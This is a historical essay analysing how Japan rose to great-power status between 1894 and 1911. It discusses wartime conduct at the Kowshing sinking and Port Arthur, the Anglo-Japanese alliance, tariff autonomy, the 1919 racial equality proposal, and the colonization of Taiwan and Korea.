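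A British naval court in Shanghai accepted the Japanese account later that month. According to The National Archives' *The First Sino-Japanese War and the ‘Kowshing’ Incident*, calls for a Japanese indemnity stopped after British jurists found the sinking lawful. The owners still wanted compensation, and Howland (2008), in *The Sinking of the S.S. Kowshing*, traces ten years of negotiations that ended when China paid for the ship Japan had sunk. He argues that the Foreign Office set aside the legal experts' judgment and insisted that China was responsible in order to protect British trade and strengthen Japan in East Asia.

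### Port Arthur

On 21 November 1894 the Japanese Second Army took Port Arthur, a fortified naval base on the Liaodong Peninsula in Manchuria. Its soldiers had found the mutilated bodies of captured comrades, and they killed Chinese people in the town for several days. Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold, partly because the sources count different people.

| Source | Deaths | Who the dead were |
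|---|---|---|
| James Creelman, correspondent of the *New York World* | "practically the entire population" | Unarmed inhabitants |
| Takahashi | No total | Soldiers, and a very few civilians hit by stray shots |
| Ariga | About 2,000 bodies in the streets | About 500 non-combatants |
| Miyazaki | More than 1,500 | Nearly all the Chinese whom the troops could find |
| The memorial at the mass grave | About 20,000 | Soldiers and civilians |

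Ariga was in the town and gave the most detail, but he worked for the army. He also described bodies in the streets, while Creelman reported that soldiers had killed people in their houses. Japanese officials said that most civilians had left before the battle. If so, the memorial's figure would be too high, but the claim also served the officials' defence. Even Ariga's figure of 500 non-combatants killed would make this a massacre.

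European newspapers gave the Port Arthur massacre a sentence or two until Creelman's cable of 11 December, which Far Outliers' *Reporting from the Sino-Japanese War, 1894* (2005) reproduces. He called it the first stain on Japanese civilization. The foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, replied that the dead were mostly soldiers who had put on civilian clothes, that 355 prisoners were being treated kindly and were on their way to Tokyo, and that Chinese atrocities had provoked the troops. Under the rules of the time, the civilian clothes might have excused killing armed men on the first day, but not killing people who had stopped fighting.

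Mutsu also admitted more than this defence suggests. In a statement that the *World* printed on 17 December, quoted in *A Tale of Darkest Massacre*, he conceded that enraged soldiers had inflicted "vengeance without discrimination". He promised an inquiry, but it led to no punishments. Japanese officials also bribed newspapers, according to Lai. Ariga, more candid than the army on this point, wrote that the reasons its commander had given headquarters for the killings were untenable in international law.

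The timing was dangerous for Japan because its new treaty with the United States, signed in Washington on 22 November, still needed the Senate's consent. The *World* argued that Japan did not deserve the treaty. By Mutsu's account, the American secretary of state warned the Japanese minister that the Senate would be hard to persuade if the reports were true. But other correspondents cast doubt on parts of Creelman's story, and the *Times* reported a widespread view that the best European armies had done similar things. The massacre caused alarm in Tokyo, but the Senate approved the treaty in February 1895.

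### Did skilled defence matter more than obedience?

Miyazaki argues that obeying the rules gave Japan only ordinary membership of international society, and that high rank came from skill in handling its own breaches. She says a government can correct a mistake by admitting it and acting differently, as Japan did when it issued manuals and appointed legal advisers. It can also persuade others that the act had been lawful, as Suematsu, Siebold, Ariga and Takahashi tried to do.

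She measures rank by what leading publicists wrote. In the 1880s they praised Japan's progress but did not rank it with the Western powers. Westlake wrote in 1899 that Japan was passing "from the oriental to the European class", and cited its conduct in the war. In 1904 James Atlay, the editor of a standard English textbook, wrote that Japan's right to rank with civilized communities was now clearly established.

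The dates weaken what looks like her best example, the *Kowshing*. She describes Westlake and Holland as repeating Japan's arguments, but Westlake's letter appeared four days before Siebold went to the Foreign Office and a week before Suematsu's report, and Holland's letter also came before both. The two professors already knew Japanese lawyers from international associations, which may have made them readier to trust Japan. But they did not need Japan to supply the argument, since English lawyers had long held that a war could start without a declaration. Howland's evidence that British policy settled who paid weakens her argument further.

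The skilled defence of Japan's conduct at Port Arthur largely failed. Foreign publicists accepted that the troops had been provoked, but not that all the dead were combatants. In an 1895 lecture, soon after the war, Holland called the massacre "detestable" and said that women and children had been killed in cold blood for four days. He nevertheless judged that Japan had otherwise fought in a manner worthy of the most civilized nations of Western Europe. He said this before Ariga's French book appeared and four years before Takahashi's English one. Atlay likewise excused a "solitary though deplorable lapse" because of Japan's care on every other occasion. Both men were persuaded by the rest of Japan's record, which suggests that compliance was important.

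Atlay also limited his statement to the "purposes of international law", which here means legal membership, not rank as a great power. Miyazaki acknowledges that in 1895 Russia, Germany and France made Japan return the Liaodong Peninsula, including Port Arthur. Her evidence shows that good lawyers limited the damage and won Japan influential friends, but not that they mattered more than the army's general conduct or Japan's victory. Without the victory, fewer Europeans would have studied that conduct so closely.

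### Russian prisoners, 1904–05

The war with Russia was the first in which both sides pledged to follow the international laws of war, according to *Sovereignty and the Laws of War* (2011). Both had ratified the Hague Convention of 1899, which turned much of the Brussels draft into binding law. The convention required captors to treat prisoners humanely, feed and house them like their own troops, and run an office to answer inquiries about them.

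Japan captured about 79,000 Russians and held roughly 72,000 of them in some 29 Japanese towns. Russia held only about 2,000 Japanese. At Matsuyama, one of the first towns to receive prisoners, captured officers could visit the hot springs, and some rented houses. When the Russian base at Port Arthur surrendered in January 1905, Japan let officers go home if they promised not to fight again. Ariga published a report on the Red Cross's work in the war. Takahashi (1908), who had served on the foreign ministry's legal committee, wrote another English book on the legal questions the war raised.

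Russian officers complained about crowded lodgings, unfamiliar food and limits on their movements. At the front, each side accused the other of killing wounded men.

The way Japan started the war caused a larger dispute. Its torpedo boats attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur on the night of 8 February 1904, two days before it declared war. Japan had broken off relations on 6 February, and its defenders said this was warning enough. Kaneko Kentarō, whom the government had sent to win over American opinion, told reporters that international law required no declaration, as Holland had said of the *Kowshing*. Many continental lawyers disagreed. Holland notes that the attack revived the earlier controversy and led the Institute to study the question. In 1906 it resolved that hostilities should not begin without a clear warning, and the Hague Convention of 1907 made this a treaty rule.

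### Chinese and Russian enemies

The *Naniwa* fought again in August 1904, in the battle that sank the Russian cruiser *Rurik*. This time the Japanese squadron rescued more than 600 of the enemy crew. This contrasts starkly with the treatment of the Chinese in the *Kowshing*'s lifeboats, though by 1904 Japan had a decade more experience and its enemy was bound by the same convention.

Japanese ideas about the enemy probably mattered too. In 1894 Fukuzawa Yukichi, Japan's best-known advocate of Western learning, called the war with China one "between civilization and barbarism". Ariga compared the Chinese to Turks, Arabs and American Indians, peoples whom Europeans had often fought without applying their own rules. Japan fought Russia in 1904–05 mostly on Chinese soil, and its troops executed Chinese civilians whom they accused of spying for the Russians. The writer Lu Xun, then a medical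 student in Japan, recalled seeing a lantern slide of such an execution, with other Chinese looking on.

But Japan did not treat all Chinese badly or all Russians well. When the Chinese naval base of Weihaiwei fell in February 1895, Japan released thousands of captured soldiers. A letter from a Japanese soldier on Sakhalin, an island Japan invaded in July 1905, describes his unit shooting about 180 Russians the day after they surrendered. One letter cannot show how common such killings were, but it suggests that being European did not always protect a prisoner.

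Foreign witnesses did not guarantee restraint either. European officers and reporters saw the killing at Port Arthur in 1894 but could not stop it. The restraint at Weihaiwei came less than two months after Mutsu's apology in the *World*, which fits the idea that the government tightened discipline once foreign opinion had turned against it. The government was certainly paying attention to that opinion, since Lai records that it had Holland's lecture translated into Japanese and distributed to its officers.

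## What did Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 change?

Japan could not keep everything it had won from China, despite its victory and the praise of European lawyers. In the Treaty of Shimonoseki, signed on 17 April 1895, China ceded Taiwan and the Liaodong Peninsula. Six days later, in what historians call the Triple Intervention, the Russian, German and French ministers in Tokyo advised Japan to give the peninsula back for the sake of peace in the Far East. Britain declined to take Japan's side, and Japan could not fight three powers at once, so it gave up the peninsula in return for a larger indemnity. In 1898 Russia leased the same land from China and made Port Arthur a base for its fleet.

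### Ships, divisions and loans

Japan had begun to buy modern battleships before the intervention. In 1893 the parliament voted money for two, after the emperor offered part of his household income and officials gave up a tenth of their salaries. One of them, the *Fuji*, was the first battleship built for the Japanese navy, according to the Science Museum Group's *HIJMS Fuji 1896*. A London shipyard launched it in 1896. Japan's only battleship in service at the time had been captured from China, and captured ships made up about a fifth of the fleet's 79,000 tons.

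Memorial Ship Mikasa's *Build of Mikasa* presents the larger programme, for six battleships and six armoured cruisers, as an answer to the intervention. The *Mikasa*, the last of the battleships, entered service in March 1902. British yards built all six battleships, while Germany and France, which had just forced Japan out of Liaodong, each built one of the cruisers. By 1904 the navy's tonnage was roughly three times that of 1896, and the army had grown from seven divisions to thirteen.

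Japan's military spending rose from about 23 million yen in 1893 to about 110 million in 1897, around half of the national budget. China's indemnity paid for much of this. It came to some 360 million yen, about four times the Japanese government's annual spending before the war with China, and most of it went to the army and navy. Domestic bonds and higher taxes, above all on land and sake, covered much of the rest.

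The war with Russia cost Japan about 1.7 billion yen. Japan borrowed nearly half of that abroad, in four loans with a face value of £82 million. Bankers in London and New York shared the first loan in May 1904, at 6 percent, and took Japan's customs revenue as security, although Japan still could not set all its own duties. After more Japanese victories, they lent at 4.5 percent.

### The alliance of 1902

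Japan also sought an ally so that it would not face several powers alone again. The British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, and the Japanese minister, Hayashi Tadasu, signed an alliance in London on 30 January 1902. History Today's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Alliance* calls it the first alliance between a European country and an Asian power against a Western rival.

Britain and Japan wanted different things from their 1902 alliance. The *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan Relative to China and Corea* (UK Treaty Series, 1902) states that Britain's interests lay mainly in China, while Japan was also interested "in a peculiar degree" in Korea. Britain wanted help containing Russia, which had occupied Manchuria in 1900, without keeping a much larger fleet in the East. Japan wanted freedom to act against Russia in Korea. *The Russo-Japanese War* points out that Japan also feared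 its trade could be shut out of Russian, German and French zones if the powers divided China. Some British ministers doubted the value of the alliance. Arthur Balfour, soon to be prime minister, opposed it because it did nothing to defend India.

If either ally went to war with one power to defend these interests, the other had to stay neutral and try to keep other states out. If a second power joined the enemy, the ally had to enter the war. So when Japan attacked Russia in February 1904, Britain did not have to fight. But if France, Russia's ally since 1894, had joined the war, it would have faced the British navy too.

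The treaty never mentions France, and France had other reasons to stay out. It had allied with Russia chiefly against Germany, and it was negotiating a settlement of its colonial disputes with Britain, which the two governments concluded in April 1904. The treaty was therefore one of several obstacles to French intervention, but it let Japan plan for a war against Russia alone, which it could not have done in 1895.

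### What followed the victory

Port Arthur fell after a siege of several months. The Japanese army won at Mukden in March 1905, and in May Tōgō Heihachirō, who had sunk the *Kowshing* in 1894, destroyed the Russian fleet sent from the Baltic. These changes followed:

- **12 August 1905.** Britain and Japan renewed their alliance and extended it to India.
- **5 September 1905.** Russia signed the Treaty of Portsmouth in New Hampshire, where the American president, Theodore Roosevelt, had arranged talks. It gave up its lease of the Liaodong Peninsula, the railway running north from there, and the southern half of Sakhalin. It also accepted Japan's predominance in Korea.
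- **From November 1905.** Japan and the great powers began to raise their legations in each other's capitals to embassies.
- **17 July 1911.** New commercial treaties gave Japan tariff autonomy.

Only the Portsmouth terms resulted purely from the war. They disappointed many Japanese because Russia paid no indemnity, and crowds rioted in Tokyo from 5 to 7 September. But this time no group of powers made Japan hand Liaodong back. China, which still owned the peninsula, agreed in December to the transfer of Russia's lease to Japan.

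The Anglo-Japanese alliance would have come up for renewal in any case, but the war changed its terms. It made Balfour worry more about a Russian threat to India, and he pressed to extend the alliance, hoping to use Japanese troops in India. Under the new agreement, printed in UK Treaty Series (1905), Japan recognized Britain's right to take whatever measures it found necessary near the Indian frontier.

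The great powers exchanged ambassadors with one another but usually sent smaller states only a minister, who headed a legation. Adam Matthew Publications' *Foreign Office Files for Japan and the Far East* connects Japan's rise in diplomatic rank with the war, and lists new Japanese embassies in London, Washington, Paris, Berlin, Vienna, Rome and St Petersburg. The biographical collection *Britain & Japan* links it instead to the alliance of 1902. The war is the more likely cause, since Britain had been Japan's ally for more than three years before Sir Claude MacDonald became its first ambassador in Tokyo in November 1905. China kept only legations. An embassy did not guarantee equality, though, because the powers had kept ambassadors in Constantinople for generations without giving up their consular courts there.

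Miyazaki dates Japan's high rank to its war with China and argues that the alliance with Britain and the defeat of Russia only cemented it. The alliance supports her argument, because a great power had accepted Japan as a partner before Japan defeated a European state. The embassies, which she counts among the signs of recognition, fit her argument less well, because governments granted them only ten years after the war with China.

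### Tariff autonomy in 1911

Of the changes that followed the war, Japan's full control over its tariff owed least to it. Japan already had the right to end the treaty of 1894 in July 1911. The war left Japan short of revenue, which gave the government a stronger motive to seek control. It also made the talks harder because British opinion had turned against Japan, largely over its restrictions on foreign trade in Manchuria, as Ayako Hotta-Lister explains in Cortazzi and colleagues.

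Komura Jutarō, now foreign minister, wanted every power to bargain for lower duties by offering Japan something in return. Britain charged no duty on most imports, so it had almost nothing to offer. Komura calculated that duties on British goods might rise to three or even five times their old level. Manufacturers in Lancashire and Yorkshire protested. In August 1910 Katō Takaaki, the Japanese ambassador in London, warned Komura that opponents of the tariff were saying the Anglo-Japanese alliance, due to expire in 1915, should not continue. Japan also needed to borrow more money in London.

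Komura then presented a one-sided concession as an exchange. Britain promised to keep admitting certain Japanese goods, such as silk cloth and lacquerware, free of duty, and Japan cut its new rates on British cotton, woollens and iron. A year after signing, either government could give notice to revise or cancel these rates. Hotta-Lister considers this arrangement as good as full tariff autonomy. The United States signed its treaty in February 1911, and Britain signed on 3 April.

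Some Japanese newspapers complained that Britain had given virtually nothing. MacDonald believed that Japan might not have made the concessions if it had been sure of the alliance. Victory had raised Japan's rank, but Japan limited its use of its new equal terms because it wanted to keep its chief ally, and it left the tariff rates on British goods unchanged until 1918.

### How others saw the victory

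In the Ottoman Empire, Russia's defeat pleased almost everyone, since Russia had taken more Ottoman territory than any other power. The writer Halide Edib named her baby son Togo after the Japanese admiral. Opponents of Sultan Abdülhamid II, who had closed parliament in 1878, also saw the war as a constitutional state's victory over an autocracy. They forced him to restore the Ottoman constitution in 1908. That autumn two of their leaders went to London and asked Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, for an alliance, calling their country the Japan of the Near East, but he declined.

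Siam's rulers already knew Japan well. The crown prince, Vajiravudh, had visited on his way home from studying in England, and a Japanese lawyer, Masao Tokichi, was helping to draft the Siamese penal code. After Vajiravudh became king, some of the young officers who plotted in 1912 to limit his power saw Japan as proof that a constitution made an Asian country stronger.

In British India the young Jawaharlal Nehru, a future prime minister, followed the war eagerly and bought books on Japan. The Vietnamese nationalist Phan Bội Châu went to Japan in 1905 to seek help against France, and later brought students there. But Japan was now a colonial power with allies to consider. It had agreed to support British rule in India while Indian nationalists were celebrating its victories. In 1907 Japan and France agreed to respect each other's Asian possessions, and within two years Japan had expelled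 Phan and dispersed his students.

### The racial equality proposal of 1919

Japan entered the First World War on Britain's side and went to the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 as one of five great powers. On 24 March the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Italy began to meet on their own as the Council of Four. Japan asked several times for a seat. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, suggested answering that the four were studying "purely European questions". Japanese officers at the conference told Tokyo that Japan was not really a great power. This account comes from Shimazu's 1995 Oxford thesis, *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, which is based on Japanese, British and American records.

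By then the Japanese delegates, Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi, had spent weeks trying to get a clause on equality into the covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations. Their draft of 13 February would have bound members to give foreigners from other member states "equal and just treatment in every respect", without distinction of race or nationality. They attached it to an article on religious freedom, but the commission drafting the covenant, chaired by the American president Woodrow Wilson, dropped the whole article.

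The strongest opposition came from the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire, which controlled their own immigration. Australia kept out Asian immigrants with a dictation test. An official read out fifty words in a European language and refused entry to anyone who could not write them down. After 1905 he could use any prescribed language, so he could fail anyone he chose. The law never mentioned race, which spared Britain some embarrassment with its Japanese ally. The Australian prime minister, William Hughes, saw the Japanese clause as a threat to this system. He faced an election, and public opinion supported him.

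In late March the Canadian prime minister, Robert Borden, suggested a milder wording, and all the Dominion leaders but Hughes accepted it. Hughes walked out of the meeting and later threatened to make an inflammatory speech before the full conference. The South African premier, Louis Botha, told Makino, "strictly between ourselves, I think he is mad!" The British government would not overrule Hughes, and New Zealand increasingly followed him.

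Hughes had some reason to be suspicious. Makino and Chinda had both dealt with the Californian law of 1913 that kept Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, and their first drafts were about the treatment of foreigners. At the end of March they rejected a formula that named immigration and naturalization as domestic matters. Shimazu concludes that the foreign ministry hoped to help Japanese emigrants, but Japan also wanted to secure its rank among the Western powers. She finds little sign that Japan was seeking equality for all races.

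On 11 April Makino asked only for a phrase in the preamble endorsing "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals". Lord Robert Cecil, for Britain, replied that the words were either meaningless or an opening for interference in the domestic affairs of member states. According to the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Documentary History*, he added that Japan's permanent seat on the League's executive council already made it the equal of the other great powers. Vittorio Orlando of Italy thought the commission had to accept the principle once someone had raised it.

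Makino insisted on a vote. Eleven of the seventeen members present voted in favour: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia. Wilson did not call for votes against. The members who did not support the clause came from the British Empire, the United States, Portugal, Poland and Romania. The Wilson library's summary gives the result as a defeat by seventeen to eleven, which cannot be right because the commission had only nineteen members.

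Wilson then ruled that the amendment had failed because the commission's decisions had to be unanimous and there was strong opposition. Makino and the French objected that the commission had chosen the League's headquarters by majority vote. Wilson's argument was not new, since Cecil had told the Japanese in February that a bare majority could not settle so serious a matter. But Wilson had let other questions pass without unanimity, as KQED notes. The ruling allowed him to defeat the clause without openly opposing it. He wanted to keep a public quarrel with Australia from endangering the League, which already faced hostility in the American Senate. The Japanese clause was unpopular there too.

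Some American delegates believed that Japan had raised the issue only to get its way over Shantung, the Chinese province where it had taken over Germany's possessions. Shortly before the conference's full session on 28 April, Makino did warn Balfour that the position would be very serious if Japan suffered a second rebuff, over Shantung. The Council of Four granted Japan's claims there on 30 April. That suggests the first rebuff improved Japan's bargaining position, but Japan had sought equal treatment for its emigrants for years.

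At the full session Makino expressed the "poignant regret" of the Japanese government and people (reported in Papers Past's *A Rejection of Racial Equality*) but did not ask for another vote. The prime minister, Hara Takashi, had already decided that the issue was not worth leaving the League over. Japan held a permanent seat on the League's council when the United States Congress barred nearly all Japanese immigration in 1924.

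## Did taking Taiwan and Korea make Japan a great power?

In 1919, while Japan's delegates in Paris were asking for the equal treatment of foreigners, Japan ruled some twenty million Taiwanese and Koreans, who had no representatives in its parliament. It had gained control of Korea partly through consular courts, foreign advisers and treaties, much as Western governments had limited Japan's sovereignty. Japanese officials hoped that showing they could run colonies would win Japan Western respect.

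### The treaty of 1876

Korea had paid tribute to China for centuries, and it dealt with Japan through the lords of Tsushima, a Japanese island near the Korean coast. After 1868 the Meiji government tried to replace this arrangement with ordinary diplomatic relations. Korean officials refused the new government's first letter, partly because it gave the Japanese ruler a title that they reserved for the emperor of China.

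In September 1875 the Japanese warship *Un'yō* entered Korean waters near Kanghwa, an island close to Seoul, supposedly to survey the coast. Korean gunners fired on it. The Japanese almost certainly intended this, according to Suzuki's doctoral thesis, *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society* (2005). Early the next year Kuroda Kiyotaka and Inoue Kaoru, the future foreign minister, arrived with warships to demand a treaty. A Japanese newspaper noted the resemblance to Perry's expedition.

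The *Treaty of Peace and Friendship*, dated 26 February 1876 in "The World and Japan" Database, described Korea in its first article as an independent state with the same rights as Japan. Under Article X, printed in the *Directory and Chronicle 1888*, Japanese authorities tried any Japanese who committed an offence against a Korean in the open ports. Koreans in Japan received no such privilege. *The Treaty of Amity and Commerce Between the United States and Japan* has an almost identical clause, which gave Americans in Japan the position that the Japanese now held in Korea. In August 1876 Korea also agreed to admit Japanese goods duty-free and could not tax them until 1883, whereas Japan had at least kept a tariff of about 5 percent.

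Korean negotiators did not necessarily see Article X as a loss, because Japanese traders in Korea had long answered to their own officials. Grishina, in *Reevaluating the Circumstances Surrounding the Conclusion of the 1876 Ganghwa Treaty*, notes that Korean historians have traditionally stressed that Japan forced Korea to sign. Japan's warships support that view. But King Kojong had been trying to reopen talks before the ships came, so force may have affected the terms and timing more than the decision to have a treaty.

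In October 1895, a group of Japanese organized by Japan's minister in Seoul, Miura Gorō, broke into the palace and murdered Queen Min, who opposed Japanese influence. Korea could not try them. Japan recalled Miura and more than forty others, and a court in Hiroshima released them all for lack of evidence.

### Prestige or security?

Suzuki argues that members of European international society treated one another as equals and tried to coexist, but also claimed a duty to bring civilization to outsiders, by force if necessary. Japan's leaders had first been treated as outsiders, in the treaties of the 1850s, and they understood both practices. Suzuki concludes that they set out to show they could act as a civilized power towards the uncivilized, as well as obey the rules among equals.

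His earliest example is an expedition to Taiwan in 1874, to punish islanders who had killed shipwrecked sailors from the Ryukyu kingdom. China governed only part of Taiwan, and Charles LeGendre, an American adviser, told the Japanese government that international law allowed a civilized country to take over the task China had neglected. Popular prints showed the Japanese soldiers with Western clothes and haircuts, and the islanders as cannibals, though there was little evidence of cannibalism. China paid an indemnity. In 1879 Japan abolished the Ryukyu kingdom, which had sent tribute to both China and Japan, and made it the prefecture of Okinawa.

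Japan could also switch between treating Korea as outside international law and treating it as an independent state. In early 1876 Chinese officials quoted a Western textbook of international law to object that the *Un'yō* had been surveying in Korean territorial waters. The Japanese envoy, Mori Arinori, replied that Korea had not entered treaty relations and so was outside international law. Within weeks Japan signed a treaty with Korea as an independent state.

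Other historians put security first. A German officer advising the Japanese army described Korea as a dagger pointed at Japan's heart. In 1890 Prime Minister Yamagata Aritomo argued that Japan had to defend a "cordon of interest" beyond its borders, including Korea, before Russia finished the Trans-Siberian Railway. Domestic politics mattered too. *Revisiting the Origin of Modern Korea-Japan Relations* traces Japan's aims in the 1876 treaty to circumstances at home and abroad, and some historians suspect that a government faction arranged the *Un'yō* incident to strengthen its position. By the 1890s opposition politicians were attacking the government's foreign policy.

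Suzuki accepts that these motives existed, so the disagreement is about how much prestige adds to them. Security and relative strength explain the timing better than prestige does. In 1884 Japan's minister in Seoul supported a coup by Korean reformers, and Chinese troops defeated it. Japan then avoided a clash over Korea for almost ten years while it built up its forces. Prestige is more useful for explaining some of Japan's methods. When Japan ordered the Ryukyu king to stop sending tribute to China, it justified the order by international law, which meant nothing to him, and Suzuki thinks the justification was really meant for a Western audience.

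But Japan's sense of superiority over its neighbours, and its ambition to dominate them, were older than its contact with the West. As Shahabuddin points out, the lords of Satsuma in southern Japan had subdued Ryukyu in 1609, and Japanese rulers had long claimed a superiority over Korea that Koreans never accepted. Europe supplied the treaties and the vocabulary for pursuing that ambition, along with the fear that another power would act first.

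### Taiwan as a showcase

Japan demanded Taiwan at the peace talks of 1895 before its troops had landed on the main island. The navy wanted a base near southern China, and some officials feared that France would take the island if Japan did not. Local officials and gentry declared a republic in May, hoping that a European government would intervene, but none did. The Japanese army took the last major city, Tainan, in October. Disease killed more than 4,000 of its soldiers, many times the number who died in combat. Perhaps 14,000 Taiwanese died in the invasion, and guerrillas kept fighting until 1902. By the colonial government's own count, it killed about 12,000 "bandits" in the last five years of the resistance, some after they had surrendered.

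Tokyo asked its foreign legal advisers how to govern Taiwan. William Kirkwood, an Englishman, recommended something like a British crown colony, with its own laws. Michel Lubon, a Frenchman, preferred to bring the island gradually under Japanese law. A law of 1896 came closer to Kirkwood's advice. It let the governor-general, a general or admiral, issue ordinances with the force of law.

Japan therefore applied a different standard of justice in Taiwan. It had dropped flogging from its own penal code while trying to satisfy Western critics. In 1904 the colonial government brought it back for Taiwanese and Chinese men, but not for Japanese. Japan had also kept opium out of its own ports, while in Taiwan the government sold it to licensed smokers through a monopoly.

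Gotō Shimpei, a doctor who ran Taiwan's civil administration from 1898 to 1906, surveyed the land, extended the railway and improved sanitation. Monopolies on opium, salt and camphor paid for much of this work. In the early years some Japanese politicians had talked of selling the island, but by 1905 it no longer needed a subsidy from Tokyo. Gotō's government also wanted foreigners to know about this success. In 1907 a London publisher released *Japanese Rule in Formosa*, a translation of a book by Takekoshi Yosaburō, a member of the Japanese parliament. Takekoshi wrote that Westerners had long thought the work of colonizing belonged to them alone, and that Japan now wished to share it. Gotō wrote the preface, and the colonial government approved of the account. At an exhibition in London in 1910, Japan displayed its colonial achievements and a "village" where indigenous Taiwanese lived in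 front of visitors.

### The protectorate over Korea

The war of 1894–95 ended China's influence in Korea, but Russia soon competed with Japan in its place. After the queen's murder, Kojong spent a year in the Russian legation. In 1897 he took the title of emperor to mark Korea's equality with its neighbours, and in 1903 Korea joined the Geneva Convention, as Japan had done. It declared itself neutral in January 1904, but Japanese troops entered Seoul on 9 February, at the start of the war with Russia. Korea then signed away its independence in stages:

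- **23 February 1904.** Korea agreed to follow Japan's advice on administrative reform and to let Japan occupy strategic places. Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and territory.
- **22 August 1904.** Korea accepted a financial and a diplomatic adviser whom Japan chose, and promised to consult Japan before making treaties. The diplomatic adviser was Durham Stevens, an American who had worked for the Japanese government.
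- **17 November 1905.** Japan took charge of Korea's foreign relations and placed a resident-general in Seoul, which made Korea a protectorate.
- **24 July 1907.** Korean laws and senior appointments now needed the resident-general's consent.
- **22 August 1910.** Korea's emperor ceded his sovereignty to the emperor of Japan.

By November 1905 the powers that could have objected to Japanese control of Korea had already accepted it. In July the American secretary of war, William Howard Taft, told the Japanese prime minister, Katsura Tarō, that Japanese control of Korea's treaties was a logical result of the war. Katsura assured him that Japan had no designs on the Philippines, an American colony. Japan's 1902 alliance with Britain had recognized Korea's independence, but the August 1905 version dropped this and accepted Japan's right to "guidance, control and protection" there. Russia accepted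 similar terms at Portsmouth. Howland observes in *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia* that the great powers often gave territorial claims legal force through informal understandings. Taft's conversation with Katsura was one such understanding, though it was never a treaty and historians still dispute whether it was a bargain.

Itō Hirobumi, the former Japanese prime minister, went to Seoul to obtain the protectorate treaty. With Japanese soldiers around the palace, he questioned Korea's ministers one at a time. The Korean prime minister, Han Kyu-sŏl, refused, and Japanese guards kept him out of the room. Five of the eight ministers gave in. Kojong had sent an American teacher, Homer Hulbert, to Washington with a letter asking for help under the Korean-American treaty of 1882, in which each country promised its good offices if a third power treated the other unjustly.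 President Roosevelt refused to see him, and the United States was the first country to withdraw its legation from Seoul.

### The envoys at The Hague

In 1907 Kojong secretly sent three men to the second peace conference at The Hague to argue that the treaty of 1905 was invalid. Yi Sang-sŏl, Yi Chun and Yi Wi-jong arrived in June and asked to take part. The conference's Russian president referred them to the Dutch government, which had issued the invitations. The Dutch foreign minister replied that his and other governments had accepted the treaty, and that Korea could therefore no longer conduct its own diplomacy. The envoys addressed journalists instead, and Yi Chun died in the city in July.

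Itō, now resident-general, used the mission to press Korean ministers into making Kojong abdicate in favour of his son, Sunjong. He then obtained the agreement of July 1907, and Japan disbanded the Korean army. Many of its soldiers joined guerrilla bands. The Japanese army counted more than 17,000 guerrillas killed by 1911.

### How legal language helped

Alexis Dudden, an American historian of Japan and Korea, argues that Japanese officials described their takeover of Korea in terms that Western governments already used. Her dissertation, which Suzuki quotes, starts with the treaty of 1876, in which Japan called Korea independent. Japan wanted all its foreign relations to follow international law, under which only independent states could sign treaties. Calling Korea independent also denied China any say in Korean affairs. When Itō negotiated over Korea with the Chinese statesman Li Hongzhang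 in 1885, he spoke English and so avoided the Chinese characters for "independence" and "sovereignty", whose meaning Li could have disputed.

The same status made the protectorate possible, since only a state in charge of its own foreign relations could hand them over. In 1906 Ariga Nagao, the lawyer who had defended Japan's conduct in the war with China, published a study of protectorates that used European examples. Japan was claiming the kind of control over Korea that France had claimed over Tunis in 1881.

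Officials chose the word for annexation with similar care. Kurachi Tetsukichi of the foreign ministry later recalled choosing *heigō*, then an unfamiliar term, to make clear that Korea would cease to exist as a state without suggesting that Japan was swallowing it. The treaty of 1910 presented the annexation as an offer by the Korean emperor that the Japanese emperor accepted.

The Dutch reply to the envoys is good evidence for Dudden's view, because it let the conference turn Korea away on a point of law. But the legal form probably only made it more comfortable for the powers to accept Japan's control of Korea, which they did mainly for other reasons. Britain wanted Japan's help in defending India, the United States wanted Japan to leave the Philippines alone, and Russia had lost the war.

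Japan also made legal arguments against China in Korea's name. Shinoda Jisaku, a Japanese legal adviser, argued that the land north of the Tumen River, where many Koreans had settled, had never clearly belonged to either China or Korea. In September 1909 Japan recognized the river as the border in return for railway rights in Manchuria, and Korea lost its claim. Howland nevertheless treats the episode as a successful land grab.

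Before Japan annexed Korea, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, asked it to protect British trade. Japan promised to keep Korea's customs duties for ten years. It also declared that the annexation ended the other powers' treaties with Korea, including their right to consular courts. Korea had never persuaded the powers to close those courts, but they closed them for Japan.

### Were the treaties valid?

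The dispute over the treaties had begun by 1906, when the French jurist Francis Rey argued that the treaty of 1905 was void because Japan had coerced the Korean negotiators and had guaranteed Korea's independence in 1904. International law then accepted treaties that a state signed because it had lost a war or feared one, since otherwise few peace treaties would have been valid. It did not accept treaties obtained by threatening the negotiator in person. The question is therefore whether the soldiers in and around the palace threatened the Korean state or its ministers personally. Itō said Kojong had told the ministers to seek a compromise, but Kojong denied having agreed.

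The Korean historian Yi T'ae-jin also objects to how the treaties were concluded. Kojong never ratified the treaty of 1905. In 1910 Sunjong signed the document authorizing his prime minister, Yi Wan-yong, to conclude the annexation, but the edict announcing it carried only a seal, not his signature. Some Japanese scholars reply that the treaties were unjust but legally valid, and that an agreement like that of 1905 did not need ratification. The 1905 treaty created the post of resident-general, so if it was invalid, the resident-general could hardly have obtained a lawful annexation.

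When Japan and South Korea established relations in 1965, they declared all the treaties up to 1910 "already null and void". South Korea takes this to mean that the treaties never had any force, while Japan takes it to mean that they had lapsed by 1965, after Korea became independent.

### Did colonies come before rank?

| Year | Territory | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | | Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan |
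| 1895 | Japan gained Taiwan but had to return Liaodong | |
| 1899 | | The foreign courts in Japan closed |
| 1902 | | Britain made an alliance with Japan |
| 1905 | Korea became a protectorate in November | Japan defeated Russia by September, and the powers began to upgrade their legations to embassies in November |
| 1910 | Japan annexed Korea | |
| 1911 | | Japan gained tariff autonomy |

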